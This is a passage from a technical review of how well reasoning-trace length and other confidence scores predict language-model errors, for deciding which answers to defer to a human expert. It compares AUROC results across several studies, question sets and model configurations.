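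Trace length was a strong signal on mathematics. Its AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on the three open-ended sets, but only from 0.521 to 0.798 on the two multiple-choice sets. The next table compares MATH-500 with the other four sets pooled. The pooled values are calculated from the drops that Althoubi reports.

| Model | Reasoning | AUROC of length, MATH-500 | AUROC of length, other four sets | Fall |
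|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | no | 0.929 | 0.709 | 0.220 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | yes | 0.897 | 0.736 | 0.161 |
| Gemma-3-12B | no | 0.893 | 0.713 | 0.180 |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 0.868 | 0.739 | 0.129 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 0.865 | 0.754 | 0.111 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | yes | 0.857 | 0.778 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3-32B | off | 0.854 | 0.727 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-8B | off | 0.838 | 0.727 | 0.111 |

A fall of this size means that far fewer errors reach an expert. Suppose a fifth of a model's answers are wrong, and the trace lengths for right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread. Deferring the fifth of answers with the longest traces would catch about 61% of the errors at an AUROC of 0.87, but about 43% at 0.74.

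Althoubi calls length the least portable of the signals compared, because its performance fell in all eight models. The signal seems to weaken mainly on multiple-choice questions. Overfitting cannot explain the drop, because a token count has no parameters to fit. Novelty is not a good explanation either, because the highest value in the study, 0.965, came from AMC, one of the four other sets.

### The guessing ceiling

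Multiple-choice questions limit every confidence score, because a model can be right by luck. Althoubi derives the limit from a simple model of guessing. Suppose the chance of guessing right is *c*, and the model knows the answer to a share *K* of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then *a* = *K* + (1 − *K*) × *c*, which gives

*K* = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Even an ideal score cannot tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. It can place every known answer above every wrong one, but a lucky guess beats a wrong answer only half the time. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

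ceiling = *K* / *a* + ½ × (1 − *K*) × *c* / *a*

where the first term is the share of right answers that the model knew, and the second is half the share that it guessed.

Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of the GPQA-Diamond questions for which it chose one of the four options. With *c* = 0.25, *K* is 0.181. Out of 100 questions, the model can solve about 18 and guesses on the other 82, getting 20 or 21 of those right. So 53% of its right answers are luck, and the ceiling on AUROC is 0.47 + 0.265, or 0.735. An AUROC of 0.6 is therefore more than 40% of the way from chance (0.5) to the ceiling, though it would look poor on a mathematics set.

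The ceiling rises quickly with accuracy and with the number of options. It was 0.927 for Qwen3-32B with reasoning on GPQA-Diamond, where the model answered 69.5% of questions correctly, and at least 0.98 for all eight models on MMLU-Pro. Since length never scored above 0.798 on either multiple-choice set, guessing explains only a small part of the difference between multiple choice and mathematics.

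Althoubi applied the ceiling to agreement between repeated answers, and none of the 16 measured values exceeded it. The ceiling also applies to trace length, because the argument for it holds for any score computed from the model's output. The argument assumes that the model never does worse than chance on a recognizable group of questions. If a question has a tempting wrong option, a model may choose it nearly every time, and a score that identified such questions could exceed the ceiling.

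The AUROC in these experiments counts a lucky guess as a right answer, so sending it to the expert looks like a waste of time. But someone who has to rely on the answer would probably want it checked.

### Does length need reasoning training?

Devic and colleagues concluded that length becomes a useful signal only after reasoning post-training. Althoubi's results on MATH-500 contradict this. The average AUROC was 0.872 for the four reasoning models and 0.878 for the four non-reasoning models, and Gemma-3-27B had the highest value. Althoubi had predicted in writing that reasoning would strengthen the link between length and correctness, and reported that the prediction failed.

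Althoubi attributes the disagreement to answer format. Competition mathematics problems can take a few lines or several pages to solve, so response length can increase with difficulty even in a model without reasoning training. Althoubi argues that response length barely varies on the question sets Devic and colleagues used.

Only the two Gemma models provide evidence that length can work without reasoning training. According to Althoubi, they had no reasoning post-training of any kind. If that is right, their AUROCs of 0.893 and 0.929 show that length can work well without it. Qwen3 has had reasoning training whether its reasoning mode is on or off, so switching the mode tests the effect of writing a trace, not the effect of the training.

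However, question format cannot explain what Devic and colleagues found. After reasoning training, length became more informative on the same ten question sets, so the format had not changed. Before the training, length was a weak signal even on NonambigQA, which requires free-text answers rather than multiple choice.

Althoubi's own results outside MATH-500 also favour the reasoning models. In the table above, all four have a higher AUROC on the other sets than any of the four non-reasoning models, with an average of 0.752 compared with 0.719. The difference is small, and unfinished AIME answers may account for some of it, but the errors in grading Gemma's multiple-choice answers would narrow it.

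The two findings are consistent if length is a useful signal only when it varies enough between answers. Without reasoning training, a model answers a trivia question in a sentence or two, whether its answer is right or wrong. After the training, it writes more when it is uncertain, so length then indicates uncertainty. On a mathematics problem, even a model without this training writes out its working, so the training makes less difference. Comparing the spread of lengths on each question set before and after training would test this explanation.

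Althoubi's data cannot separate the effect of format from that of subject, because all three open-ended sets are mathematics, while the multiple-choice sets are science and a mixture of subjects. The weaker signal on multiple choice could therefore come from the options, the subjects, or the kind of mistake models make on knowledge questions. A model that misremembers a fact would not necessarily produce a longer trace. Testing models on the same mathematics problems with and without options would show whether the options contribute to the weaker signal.

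The grading also differs. Devic and colleagues had a language model grade the answers, because word-overlap scores are unreliable for free text. If that model were more likely to mark long answers wrong because of their length, length would look like a better signal of error than it is, though this should matter little when the answer is a single letter.

The two positions differ little in practice for deferral. On competition mathematics, AUROC is likely to be high with or without reasoning training. On multiple-choice questions about medicine or science, both studies found values mostly between 0.5 and 0.8, and the only way to find out where in that range a particular system will fall is to test it on similar questions.

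### The same questions, different models

In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared four reasoning models on the same 150 problems from MATH-500, with three answers per problem. They sorted each model's 450 answers by length into ten equal groups and computed each group's accuracy. The next table gives the accuracy of the shortest and longest groups. The overall accuracy, errors caught and AUROC are calculated from the published accuracies of the ten groups, counting two answers in the same group as a tie.

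| Model | Accuracy, all answers | Accuracy, shortest tenth | Accuracy, longest tenth | Errors caught by deferring the longest tenth | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 80.0% | 44.4% | 25 of 91 | 0.69 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 71.1% | 84.4% | 24.4% | 34 of 130 | 0.70 |
| QwQ-32B | 77.8% | 84.4% | 73.3% | 12 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 81.1% | 93.3% | 84.4% | 7 of 85 | 0.63 |

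For DeepSeek-R1 and the small model that imitates it, accuracy was far lower in the tenth of answers with the longest reasoning traces, and deferring those answers would catch more than a quarter of the errors. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the longest tenth was slightly more accurate than the average answer. Deferring it would catch 7 errors, compared with 8 or 9 for a random tenth.

Trace length still partly predicted whether Qwen3's answers were correct. Accuracy was 94% on the three tenths of questions with the shortest traces, and between 69% and 78% in each tenth from the fourth to the ninth. The AUROC of 0.63 comes from this difference, but the difference doesn't help an expert who has time for only one question in ten. The system would have to defer more than half the questions to benefit from it.

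Zhai and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 writes long traces when it is struggling, whereas Qwen3 and QwQ write them out of habit. They took traces that had led to right answers, cut them short, and made the model answer from what remained. On MATH-500, Qwen3 and QwQ could still answer correctly without the last 91% of the steps on average, compared with 69% for DeepSeek-R1. If most of a trace is unnecessary, its length may depend more on how much checking the model usually does than on the question.

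The paper's token limit is another possible explanation for the collapse. Zhai and colleagues say they capped every trace at 8,192 tokens, but Qwen3's longest tenth averaged 8,898 words. A word normally takes at least one token, so the cap cannot have applied to Qwen3. It probably did not apply to QwQ either, since its longest tenth averaged 7,074 words. The longest tenths of the two DeepSeek models averaged 4,525 and 4,727 words, which would put them right at the limit at 1.8 tokens per word, a plausible rate for mathematical text. If the cap cut these traces off and the grader counted them as wrong, that would explain why only the DeepSeek models had a collapse.

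The accuracies are also surprisingly low. A newer version of DeepSeek-R1 got 94% of the hardest MATH questions right in Zellinger and Thomson's experiment, which allowed 100,000 tokens, and Althoubi measured about 96% for both sizes of Qwen3 on MATH-500 with reasoning on. Here, DeepSeek-R1 got a fifth of the questions wrong even among its shortest answers. Grading errors could be part of the reason. Errors unrelated to length would pull the AUROC towards 0.5, which might explain why Qwen3-30B-Thinking has an AUROC of only 0.63 when two related models had about 0.87 on the full set.

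The accuracies of the ten groups imply 1,394 correct answers across the four models, but the paper counts 1,254 when it measures how much of each trace is unnecessary, and it doesn't explain the difference. The study is a good reason to check the longest traces of each model separately, but it is weak evidence that trace length fails as a signal for Qwen3 in particular.

### When the task itself sets the length

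In all of these tests, answers are short and either right or wrong. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (Saklad, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) sets a task with longer answers that can be partly right. A model reads a research paper, about 40,000 characters long on average, and writes out the network of causes and effects it describes. The networks have between 5 and 140 events. A second language model scores the result from 0 to 1 according to how many events and links are valid and how many are missing.

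The best of ten models, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.535. The size of the network made little difference to the score. For the eight reasoning models, the average was only 0.02 to 0.06 lower on the quarter of networks with the most links than on the quarter with the fewest. Scores depended more on how explicitly the paper mentioned the events, falling by about half from the most explicit texts to the least explicit.

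Trace length would probably be a poor guide here. A network of 140 events takes far more writing than one of 5, so a length threshold would mostly send the expert the large networks, even though the model's results on them are hardly worse than on small ones. A sparse text that leaves many causes unstated could lead to a short trace and a bad result. In the case study that Saklad and colleagues describe, DeepSeek-R1 identified rainfall as a relevant factor in its reasoning but left it out of the final network, a mistake that need not lengthen the trace.

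Comparing each trace with others for networks of similar size might recover some of the signal. A system would also need a rule for which scores count as errors, because almost no network is completely right.

### Changes that affect length but not difficulty

Trace length can also shift when the questions stay the same. The largest shift in Althoubi's data came from turning reasoning on, which made the two Qwen3 models write 4.5 times as many tokens. Effort settings change length in the same way, though usually by less.

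Replacing the model has a similar effect. Qwen3-32B and Olmo-3-Think-7B were both right on 95.9% of their MATH-500 answers, but Olmo's outputs were 40% longer on average. On GPQA-Diamond, Olmo's outputs were more than twice as long, but it was also less accurate, so some of the extra length may reflect real difficulty.

Lowering the token limit from 32,000 to 8,000 cuts off the longest traces and leaves short ones unchanged. A system that defers questions when their traces exceed 10,000 tokens would then never defer any, unless it also deferred unfinished answers.

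Training that penalizes length could change more than the trace lengths themselves. Zhai and colleagues argue that models write too much because developers reward only right answers. In their mathematical model, a question requires *K* successful steps, and each attempt at a step succeeds with probability *p*. If only the final answer earns a reward, another attempt can never hurt, so the best policy is to continue until the question is solved. They recommend subtracting a penalty *λ* from the reward for every step.

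The same model implies something about deferral that the paper does not discuss. Solving a question takes *K*/*p* attempts on average, which costs *λK*/*p* in penalties and earns a reward of 1. Continuing is worthwhile only if

*K* < *p* / *λ*

With *p* = 0.5 and *λ* = 0.01, the limit is 50 steps. If a question needs 40 steps, the model makes 80 attempts on average and answers correctly. A question that needs 60 steps isn't worth starting, so the model stops immediately and gets it wrong. The wrong answers would then have the shortest traces, and deferring questions with long traces would send the expert only those the model had answered correctly.

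Real models have no advance information about how many steps a question needs, so they would probably generate many steps before stopping without a solution, and many wrong answers would still have long traces. But the example shows that a penalty on length can weaken the signal or even reverse it. Zellinger and Thomson suspected something similar when deferral by length failed to improve o3's accuracy. Anyone adopting a model advertised as more concise should test the signal again before relying on an old threshold.

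### Models behind a commercial interface

Users of commercial models have less control over these changes and can see less of them. Some services return only a summary of the trace, as with the three commercial models that Pandey and colleagues tested. The summary's word count would be a poor substitute for the trace's length, so deferral then depends on the token count the service reports. Such counts are evidently available for several 2026 models, since the HorizonMath benchmark gives average token use for GPT-5.6 Sol Max, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

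There is little evidence on whether length works as a deferral signal for these models, and it comes mainly from the multiple-choice tests by Pandey and colleagues and from HorizonMath, where the models solved very few problems. Neither an AUROC nor a difference in average length guarantees that the very longest traces contain many errors, as the results for Qwen3-30B-Thinking show.

A setting may also fail to do what its name suggests. Althoubi reports that Bahuguna (2026) tried to switch off a model's reasoning mode on a hosted service, but the provider accepted the setting and ignored it, so the output did not change. Output can also change while the user's settings stay the same, if the provider puts a different model behind the same name or changes its default effort. A user who records the distribution of token counts every week would notice a large shift in either case, but could not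 tell from the counts alone whether the questions or the model had changed.

### A fixed threshold on new questions and a new model

A length threshold chosen for one model can defer many more answers when applied to another. In the data collected by Zhai and colleagues, a limit of 2,000 words defers roughly the longest fifth of DeepSeek-R1's answers, or about 90 of 450. If the operator switches to Qwen3-30B-Thinking and keeps the limit, the expert has to check at least 225, because half of Qwen3's answers come from groups that lie entirely above 2,000 words. The number rises even though Qwen3 makes slightly fewer errors than DeepSeek-R1. About 47% of DeepSeek-R1's longest fifth was wrong, compared with 25% of Qwen3's longest half.

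Switching from Qwen3 to DeepSeek-R1 without changing the limit defers too few answers. A limit of 4,400 words sends roughly a fifth of Qwen3's answers to the expert. The longest tenth of DeepSeek-R1's answers averages 4,525 words and the next tenth only 2,580, so the same limit would defer perhaps 5% to 10% of them. Most of the 17 errors in that next tenth would reach the user.

New questions can cause the same trouble when the model stays the same. These are Althoubi's figures for Qwen3-32B with reasoning on.

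| Question set | Average output (tokens) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3,186 | 12.6% |
| MATH-500 | 4,376 | 4.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 7,219 | 30.8% |
| AMC | 7,888 | 6.8% |
| AIME | 14,535 | 23.8% |

Outputs on AMC and GPQA-Diamond have similar average lengths, but errors are more than four times as common on GPQA-Diamond. Outputs on MMLU-Pro are less than half as long as those on AMC, yet they are wrong nearly twice as often. If a system receives a mix of these questions, a threshold of 8,000 tokens will probably send the expert many correct AMC answers and let through many wrong MMLU-Pro answers.

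Resetting the threshold to a quantile of recent trace lengths would restore the expert's workload but not the error rate. If the questions change from MMLU-Pro to GPQA-Diamond, a rule that defers the 10% of questions with the longest traces still defers 10%, but the model gets 31% of all questions wrong instead of 13%. Even if the model had answered every deferred question incorrectly, 23% of the accepted answers would still be wrong.

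Operators also have to remeasure how a score relates to the error rate. Althoubi combined length with five other signals into a score, fitted it on Gemma's answers, and applied it to Olmo's. It ranked the answers almost as well as a score fitted on Olmo, with an AUROC of 0.837 against 0.870, but its calibration error was 0.343 instead of 0.097. An operator who trusted its probabilities would have badly misjudged how many errors were getting through, and could have discovered this only by grading answers from the new model.

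## Whether other confidence scores add anything to length

A threshold on trace length has to be reset whenever the questions or the model change, so an operator might prefer a different confidence score. But if the new score only tracks length, it adds nothing to a token count. Mallappa (2026) tested whether this is true of DeepConf, a popular method that scores a trace by how sure the model was of its tokens, in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*

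### An audit of DeepConf

DeepConf uses the probabilities that the model gives to the possible next tokens. At each position it takes the *k* most likely tokens (20 in this study) and computes the token confidence:

*c* = −(1/*k*) Σ log *p*

where the sum runs over those *k* tokens and *p* is the probability of each. If the model is sure of the next token, the other 19 have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms, so *c* is high. If several tokens compete, *c* is low. DeepConf averages *c* over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores the trace by its lowest average. Its developers use the score to discard weak traces before a majority vote or to stop them early.

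Mallappa ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, on 200 MATH500 problems and 300 GSM8K problems, with 16 traces per problem. The AUROC in this study compares right and wrong answers to the same problem, which was possible for 31 of the MATH500 problems and 96 of the GSM8K problems. Mallappa excluded traces that reached the 8,192-token limit without an answer.

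Mallappa removed the effect of length from a score by estimating how the score changes with the logarithm of trace length among answers to the same problem, then subtracting the part that length predicts. AUROC can then be calculated for the remainder.

| Score | AUROC, MATH500 | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| DeepConf, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

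Length did better than DeepConf on MATH500 and about as well on GSM8K. With length removed, DeepConf was no better than chance on either set. The MATH500 results are imprecise because they rest on 31 problems. The 95% intervals run from 0.019 to 0.257 for DeepConf's disadvantage and from 0.372 to 0.607 for its AUROC with length removed.

Mallappa notes that DeepConf's reported gains were for much larger models on harder problems, where the result could differ. The audit also compares attempts at the same problem, whereas a deferral system has to rank answers to different questions.

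### Why the lowest average falls as a trace grows

A longer trace has more windows, so the lowest average confidence in any window tends to be lower even if the model is no less confident overall. Similarly, one throw of a die averages 3.5, but the lowest of ten throws averages about 1.2.

Averaging over 2,048 tokens does not prevent this, because Mallappa found that most of the variation consists of slow drifts, and a window cannot smooth out a drift that lasts longer than the window. If the token confidences were independent, averaging would divide their standard deviation by √2,048, or about 45, and every window would have nearly the same average.

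Mallappa tested this explanation within single traces. When the portion examined grew from the first 2,048 tokens to the first 6,144, the lowest average fell by 0.74 on MATH500 and 0.40 on GSM8K. Shuffling each trace's tokens, which keeps the values but removes the drift, reduced the fall to 0.15. In random series with the same pattern of drift, the lowest average fell by 1.10 and 0.75, so drift alone can account for the whole fall.

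This effect cannot explain the results for short traces. A trace with fewer than 2,048 tokens has only one window, so its score is the average confidence over the whole trace. This applied to 44% of the answered MATH500 traces and 75% of those on GSM8K. Among right answers on MATH500, average confidence was almost unrelated to length, with a rank correlation of −0.08, compared with −0.50 for the lowest window average. On GSM8K, average confidence also had a correlation of −0.50 with length, so something other than taking the minimum must connect confidence with length there.

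### Hedge words and the limits of removing length

Althoubi's study of eight open model configurations found a similar result for hedge words. Counting words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" gave an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, compared with 0.868 for length alone. With the effect of length removed, the hedge-word AUROC fell to 0.474, so the count carried the same signal as the token count but was less accurate.

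Hedging may carry a little information beyond trace length. The number of hedge words divided by length still had an AUROC of 0.611. In Mallappa's data, wrong answers contained more words such as "wait" per thousand tokens than right answers to the same problem (6.7 versus 5.8 on MATH500 and 7.7 versus 6.9 on GSM8K). However, a rate can still vary with length, so neither result shows how hedging differs between right and wrong traces of the same length.

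Removing the effect of length can also produce misleading numbers. For Gemma-3-12B, it lowered the AUROC of the hedge count from 0.467 to 0.148. This drop is probably an artefact rather than evidence that hedging is a strong sign of a right answer. If most of Gemma's answers contain no hedge words, they have identical scores, and subtracting a prediction based on length leaves them ordered by length, with the longest rated most trustworthy. Length had an AUROC of 0.893 for this model, so the reverse order would give 0.107, close to the observed 0.148. Any score with many ties, such as stated confidence, could have the same problem.

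Cheng and colleagues made traces longer by lowering a model's internal confidence, so even a perfect measure of that confidence would overlap with length, and the correction would subtract the overlap. A result near 0.5 means that the score adds nothing once the length is known, though the score may still measure more than length.

### Comparing traces of similar length

*U-Space* compares a dozen confidence scores with length on larger models and across different questions, which is closer to what a deferral system has to do. Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral each answered 1,000 questions from each of four sets on mathematics, science, general knowledge and other subjects. For a second set of results, the researchers divided the answers into ten groups by token count and averaged the AUROCs computed within each group. A score that only reflects length should do little better than chance within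 a group.

To build U-Lens, the paper's own detector, the researchers took published lists of words that express doubt or certainty and worked out which directions in the model's activations make those words more likely. U-Lens measures how far the activations point towards doubt when the trace ends, then multiplies this by the average entropy of the next-token probabilities over the trace.

The table shows averages over the three models. The third column is calculated from the results for each model. The last column is the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all deferral rates. Random deferral would give an error rate of about 25.5%.

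| Score | AUROC, all answers | AUROC, similar length | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 0.686 | 0.524 | 18.0% |
| DeepConf (average confidence) | 0.678 | 0.661 | 17.6% |
| Semantic Entropy (ten samples) | 0.678 | 0.660 | 17.2% |
| Feature-Gaps (trained) | 0.688 | 0.633 | 16.6% |
| TokUR (five extra passes) | 0.696 | 0.602 | 16.2% |
| U-Lens | 0.711 | 0.692 | 16.2% |

Among traces of similar length, the AUROC of length fell from 0.686 to 0.524, while U-Lens's fell by only 0.018. DeepConf also kept nearly all of its signal, unlike in Mallappa's audit. *U-Space* averages confidence over all tokens instead of using the lowest window, but this cannot fully explain the difference, because average confidence also fell to chance in Mallappa's data once length was removed. The larger models or the comparison across different questions probably matter too. *U-Space* is the more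 relevant test for deferral.

Length came close to Feature-Gaps, which learns from graded answers, but other trained detectors did better on questions from the set they were trained on. Detectors that learned to predict correctness from the activations, using 512 graded answers from one set, had average AUROCs of 0.754 to 0.818 on other questions from that set and 0.597 to 0.691 on different sets. A simpler detector, based on the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers, reached 0.686 to 0.731 on different sets.

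### Two questions about a score

A score can contain information that length lacks and still be worse at choosing which questions to defer. The AUROC among traces of similar length shows only whether the score has that extra information. Among Magistral's traces of similar length, U-Lens had an AUROC of 0.683, compared with 0.523 for length. Over all of Magistral's answers, however, length had the higher AUROC (0.678 compared with 0.657) and the lower average error rate (24.6% compared with 25.7%). An operator who replaced length with U-Lens for this model would have let more errors through.

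That information would be most useful in combination with length. If both scores follow normal distributions with the same spread and correlation for right and wrong answers, then the best weighted sum has

AUROC of the sum = Φ(√(Φ⁻¹(*a*)² + Φ⁻¹(*b*)²))

where *a* is the AUROC of length over all answers and *b* is the AUROC of the other score among answers of equal length. With the averages in the table, adding U-Lens to length would raise the AUROC from 0.686 to about 0.76. Adding DeepConf or Semantic Entropy would raise it to about 0.74, although neither beats length alone. These are estimates from a simple model, and *U-Space* does not report such combinations.

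The same formula shows why some real signals are too weak to add much to length. Mallappa found that token confidence fluctuates slightly faster in wrong traces than in right ones. On GSM8K, a score based on this difference still had an AUROC of 0.549 after the effect of length was removed. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.636, and combining the two would raise it to 0.644 at best. When Mallappa added the two scores with equal weight, the result was no better than length alone.

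### Padding a trace with filler

*U-Space* also includes an experiment that changes trace length without changing the reasoning. Gemma 4 answered 24 short factual questions, such as the colour of snow, with an empty reasoning trace. The researchers then inserted counting sequences (1, 2, 3 and so on) of up to 20,000 tokens before the same answer. At every length, they checked that the model would still give that answer.

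Scores that add up uncertainty over the tokens, including TokUR, rose as the filler grew. Scores that average over the tokens, including DeepConf, moved towards the filler's own value. The filler was counting, which is highly predictable, so enough of it could make an uncertain answer look confident. The part of U-Lens that reads the activations at the end of the trace changed modestly and then levelled off. The researchers did not plot the complete U-Lens score, but padding should affect it too because it includes an average over the trace.

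Trace length would do worst in this experiment, because counting to 20,000 before answering that snow is white would push an easy question past any threshold. Models do not normally pad their traces this way, but the experiment is a reason to be careful with traces that contain long repetitive passages, such as lists, tables or copied text.

### Agreement between repeated answers

Agreement among several answers to the same question gave the largest improvement over length in Althoubi's data. The next table compares the earlier values for length with those for agreement over eight samples.

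| Model | Reasoning | Length, MATH-500 | Agreement, MATH-500 | Length, other sets | Agreement, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | on | 0.868 | 0.918 | 0.739 | 0.805 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 0.865 | 0.939 | 0.754 | 0.830 |
| Qwen3-8B | off | 0.838 | 0.952 | 0.727 | 0.869 |
| Qwen3-32B | off | 0.854 | 0.956 | 0.727 | 0.893 |

Agreement beat length by 0.05 to 0.08 with reasoning on and by 0.10 to 0.17 with reasoning off. With reasoning on, the extra samples also take a lot of compute. Qwen3-8B used about 7,100 tokens per question in this mode, so eight samples take about 57,000. Besides providing a confidence score, the samples let the system return the most common answer, which raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 94.8% to 96.4%.

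The advantage over length does not always appear. Semantic Entropy, one of the scores in *U-Space*, is a more elaborate form of agreement that samples ten answers, uses a second model to group those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups. Its AUROC was slightly below that of length (0.678 versus 0.686), although its average error rate was a little lower. It took at least 56 seconds per question for Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, while counting tokens took under a millisecond.

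### Errors that agreement misses

If all eight samples give the same answer, agreement is 100% whether that answer is right or wrong, so no threshold on agreement can separate the two cases. Tan and colleagues (2025), whom Althoubi cites, drew 15 samples per question and looked separately at errors where every sample gave the same wrong answer. Semantic Entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on these errors, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.88 on errors where the samples differed.

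Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. Althoubi measured this with the probability that two wrong answers to the same question, picked at random, coincide:

*C* = Σ *m*(*m* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

where *n* is the number of wrong samples, *m* is the number that give a particular wrong answer, and the sum runs over the different wrong answers. Suppose six of eight samples are wrong, five of them answering 12 and one answering 15. Then *C* is 20/30, or 0.67. It would be 1 if all six had answered 12, and 0 if all six had given different answers.

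Turning reasoning on raised the average *C* for both Qwen3 models on all five question sets. For Qwen3-8B, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA-Diamond. Because a model makes fewer errors with reasoning on, it gets different questions wrong in the two modes, which could distort the comparison. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The average still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions.

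This helps explain why agreement worked better with reasoning off. Reasoning also makes errors rarer, so a reasoning model does not necessarily produce more errors of this kind. With reasoning on, the share of questions where fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%, averaged over the two models and five sets.

Length could help when all the samples agree, because it still varies across those questions. A system could first defer the questions on which the samples disagree, then the unanimous ones with the longest traces. Althoubi does not report how well length separates right from wrong unanimous answers, which an operator would need to know to judge this rule.

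### Scores from a single trace

Pandey and colleagues' SelfDoubt score compares the amount of hedging in a trace with the amount of explicit checking. Hedging is less worrying if the model went on to verify the doubtful steps. Both counts should grow with the trace, so their ratio may depend less on length than a count of hedge words does.

Answers whose traces contained no hedging were right 96% of the time across seven models and three question sets. The system accepts these immediately and uses the full score on the rest. It answered 71% of the questions this way, with 90% accuracy. Out of 1,000 questions, it would send 290 to an expert and answer 710, and 71 of those answers would be wrong, which is far too many for a field that tolerates almost no errors.

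The rule that accepts traces without hedge words may also favour short traces. If hedge words occurred at random, on average once every 500 tokens, 37% of 500-token traces would contain none, but only 2% of 2,000-token traces would. Comparing the rule with a length threshold that accepts the same number of answers would show how much the hedge words add to length.

In *TrAC*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) test whether a finished trace supports its answer. They add a short cue after the trace that asks for the final answer again, let the model complete it, and compare the result with the original answer. The two matched for 87.6% of right traces but only 24.7% of wrong ones. Used alone as a two-valued score, matching has an AUROC of about 0.81. If a model got 100 of 1,000 questions wrong and these rates applied, deferring every mismatch would send the expert 187 questions, including 75 of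 the 100 errors. About 3% of the accepted answers would still be wrong.

The full TrAC score adds the probabilities of the repeated answer and a profile of token uncertainty along the trace. Its AUROC, averaged over five mathematics sets and three model families, was 1.8% higher than that of agreement over eight samples, and it increased response time by only 2%. For a system that already draws eight samples, adding the repeated answer and the profile raised AUROC by 4.3% over agreement alone.

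TrAC learned to weight its parts from graded answers, whereas agreement can be measured without them, so some of TrAC's advantage may come from the grading. Like the trained detectors in *U-Space*, it might lose accuracy on unfamiliar questions. The uncertainty profile also includes the lowest token probability in the trace, which tends to fall as a trace grows for the same reason as DeepConf's lowest average. A comparison with length removed would show whether this matters.

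### Choosing or combining scores

The scores differ in what an operator has to provide.

| Score | Extra generation | Graded answers | Access to the model | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | none | none | token count | AUROC 0.686 in *U-Space* |
| Agreement | seven more traces | none | final answers | 0.05 to 0.08 above length for Qwen3 with reasoning on |
| SelfDoubt | none | none | text of the trace | 90% accuracy when answering 71% |
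| TrAC | one short answer | needed | token probabilities and a way to continue the trace | 1.8% above agreement |
| U-Lens | none | none | activations and token probabilities | 0.025 above length |

The last column cannot be used to rank the scores, because the models and questions differ between studies. For a commercial model that hides its trace and token probabilities, only length and agreement are available. U-Lens also requires a one-time analysis of each model, which used 100 ordinary text passages for Magistral.

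Combining many scores may help less than their separate results suggest. Althoubi combined six signals, including length, agreement, hedge words and token probabilities. After training on MATH-500, the combination did no better than agreement alone on the other four question sets, with an average change in AUROC of −0.0003 over the eight configurations. It gained 0.014 on average in the four configurations with reasoning on, helping in three of them, but lost about 0.015 in the four without reasoning, helping in none. With so few models, this difference may be due to chance.

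The weights also changed between models. In the combination, a high probability for the answer's tokens counted as a sign of error in all four reasoning configurations, but as a sign of correctness in three of the four others. An operator who copied the weights from one kind of model to another could therefore use this signal in the wrong direction.

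## Setting the threshold when the expert is costly and can be wrong

A confidence score ranks answers, but someone still has to decide how many of the doubtful ones to send to an expert. Zellinger and Thomson assumed a perfect expert. Real experts make mistakes and charge for their time, so sending them more questions can increase errors, or reduce them at a cost greater than the benefit.

### When an imperfect expert still helps

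The system error rate is (1 − *r*) × *E(r)* + *r* × *h*, where *r* is the deferral rate, *E(r)* is the error rate among the model's accepted answers, and *h* is the expert's error rate on the deferred questions. Deferral doesn't change the errors among the accepted answers, so it lowers the system error rate only if the expert gets fewer of the deferred questions wrong than the model did.

In Zellinger and Thomson's experiment, the 38 questions with Qwen3's longest outputs included at least 10 of its 14 errors. An expert who gets 10 of those 38 questions wrong, or about 26%, breaks even. The table shows the expected number of errors across all 500 questions for experts of different quality. The last column assumes that the 0.5% error rate in the paper's conclusion refers to 20% deferral.

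| Expert's error rate on deferred questions | No deferral | 38 deferred | 100 deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| 5% | 14 | 5.9 | 7 |
| 10% | 14 | 7.8 | 12 |
| 20% | 14 | 11.6 | 22 |
| 30% | 14 | 15.4 | 32 |

Only the perfect expert should receive 100 questions rather than 38. The model gets only two of the 62 extra questions wrong, so deferring them helps only if the expert gets fewer than 3.2% of them wrong. The break-even rate has to come from these extra questions because they are the ones the change of threshold affects. An operator who used the model's 12% error rate on all 100 questions would wrongly conclude that an expert with a 5% error rate should receive them all.

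About 4% of the longest fifth of o3's outputs were wrong. Deferring those questions to an expert who got 5% of them wrong would have made the system slightly less accurate.

### Experts on the questions that models find hard

An expert's average error rate can be a poor estimate of *h*, because the deferred questions are harder than average. Zellinger and Thomson warn of an "accuracy drag" if people struggle with the same questions as the model. They did not measure it, but Li provides data on a similar effect when a second language model replaces the expert.

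Li's small model for reading clinical trials got 7.3% of the 1,218 test questions wrong, and Gemma 4 31B got 12.5% wrong. When Gemma answered the 10% of questions on which the small model was least confident, the combined accuracy rose from 92.7% to 93.3%, a gain of eight answers that could be due to chance. Deferring 20% of the questions lowered it to 91.7%, and deferring 50% lowered it to 87.7%.

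The published accuracies imply that, when 20% of questions were deferred, the small model had answered 64 of those 243 questions incorrectly and Gemma answered about 76 incorrectly. At its average error rate, Gemma would have made about 30 errors on them. Its error rate was 31% on the deferred questions, compared with 8% on the other 975.

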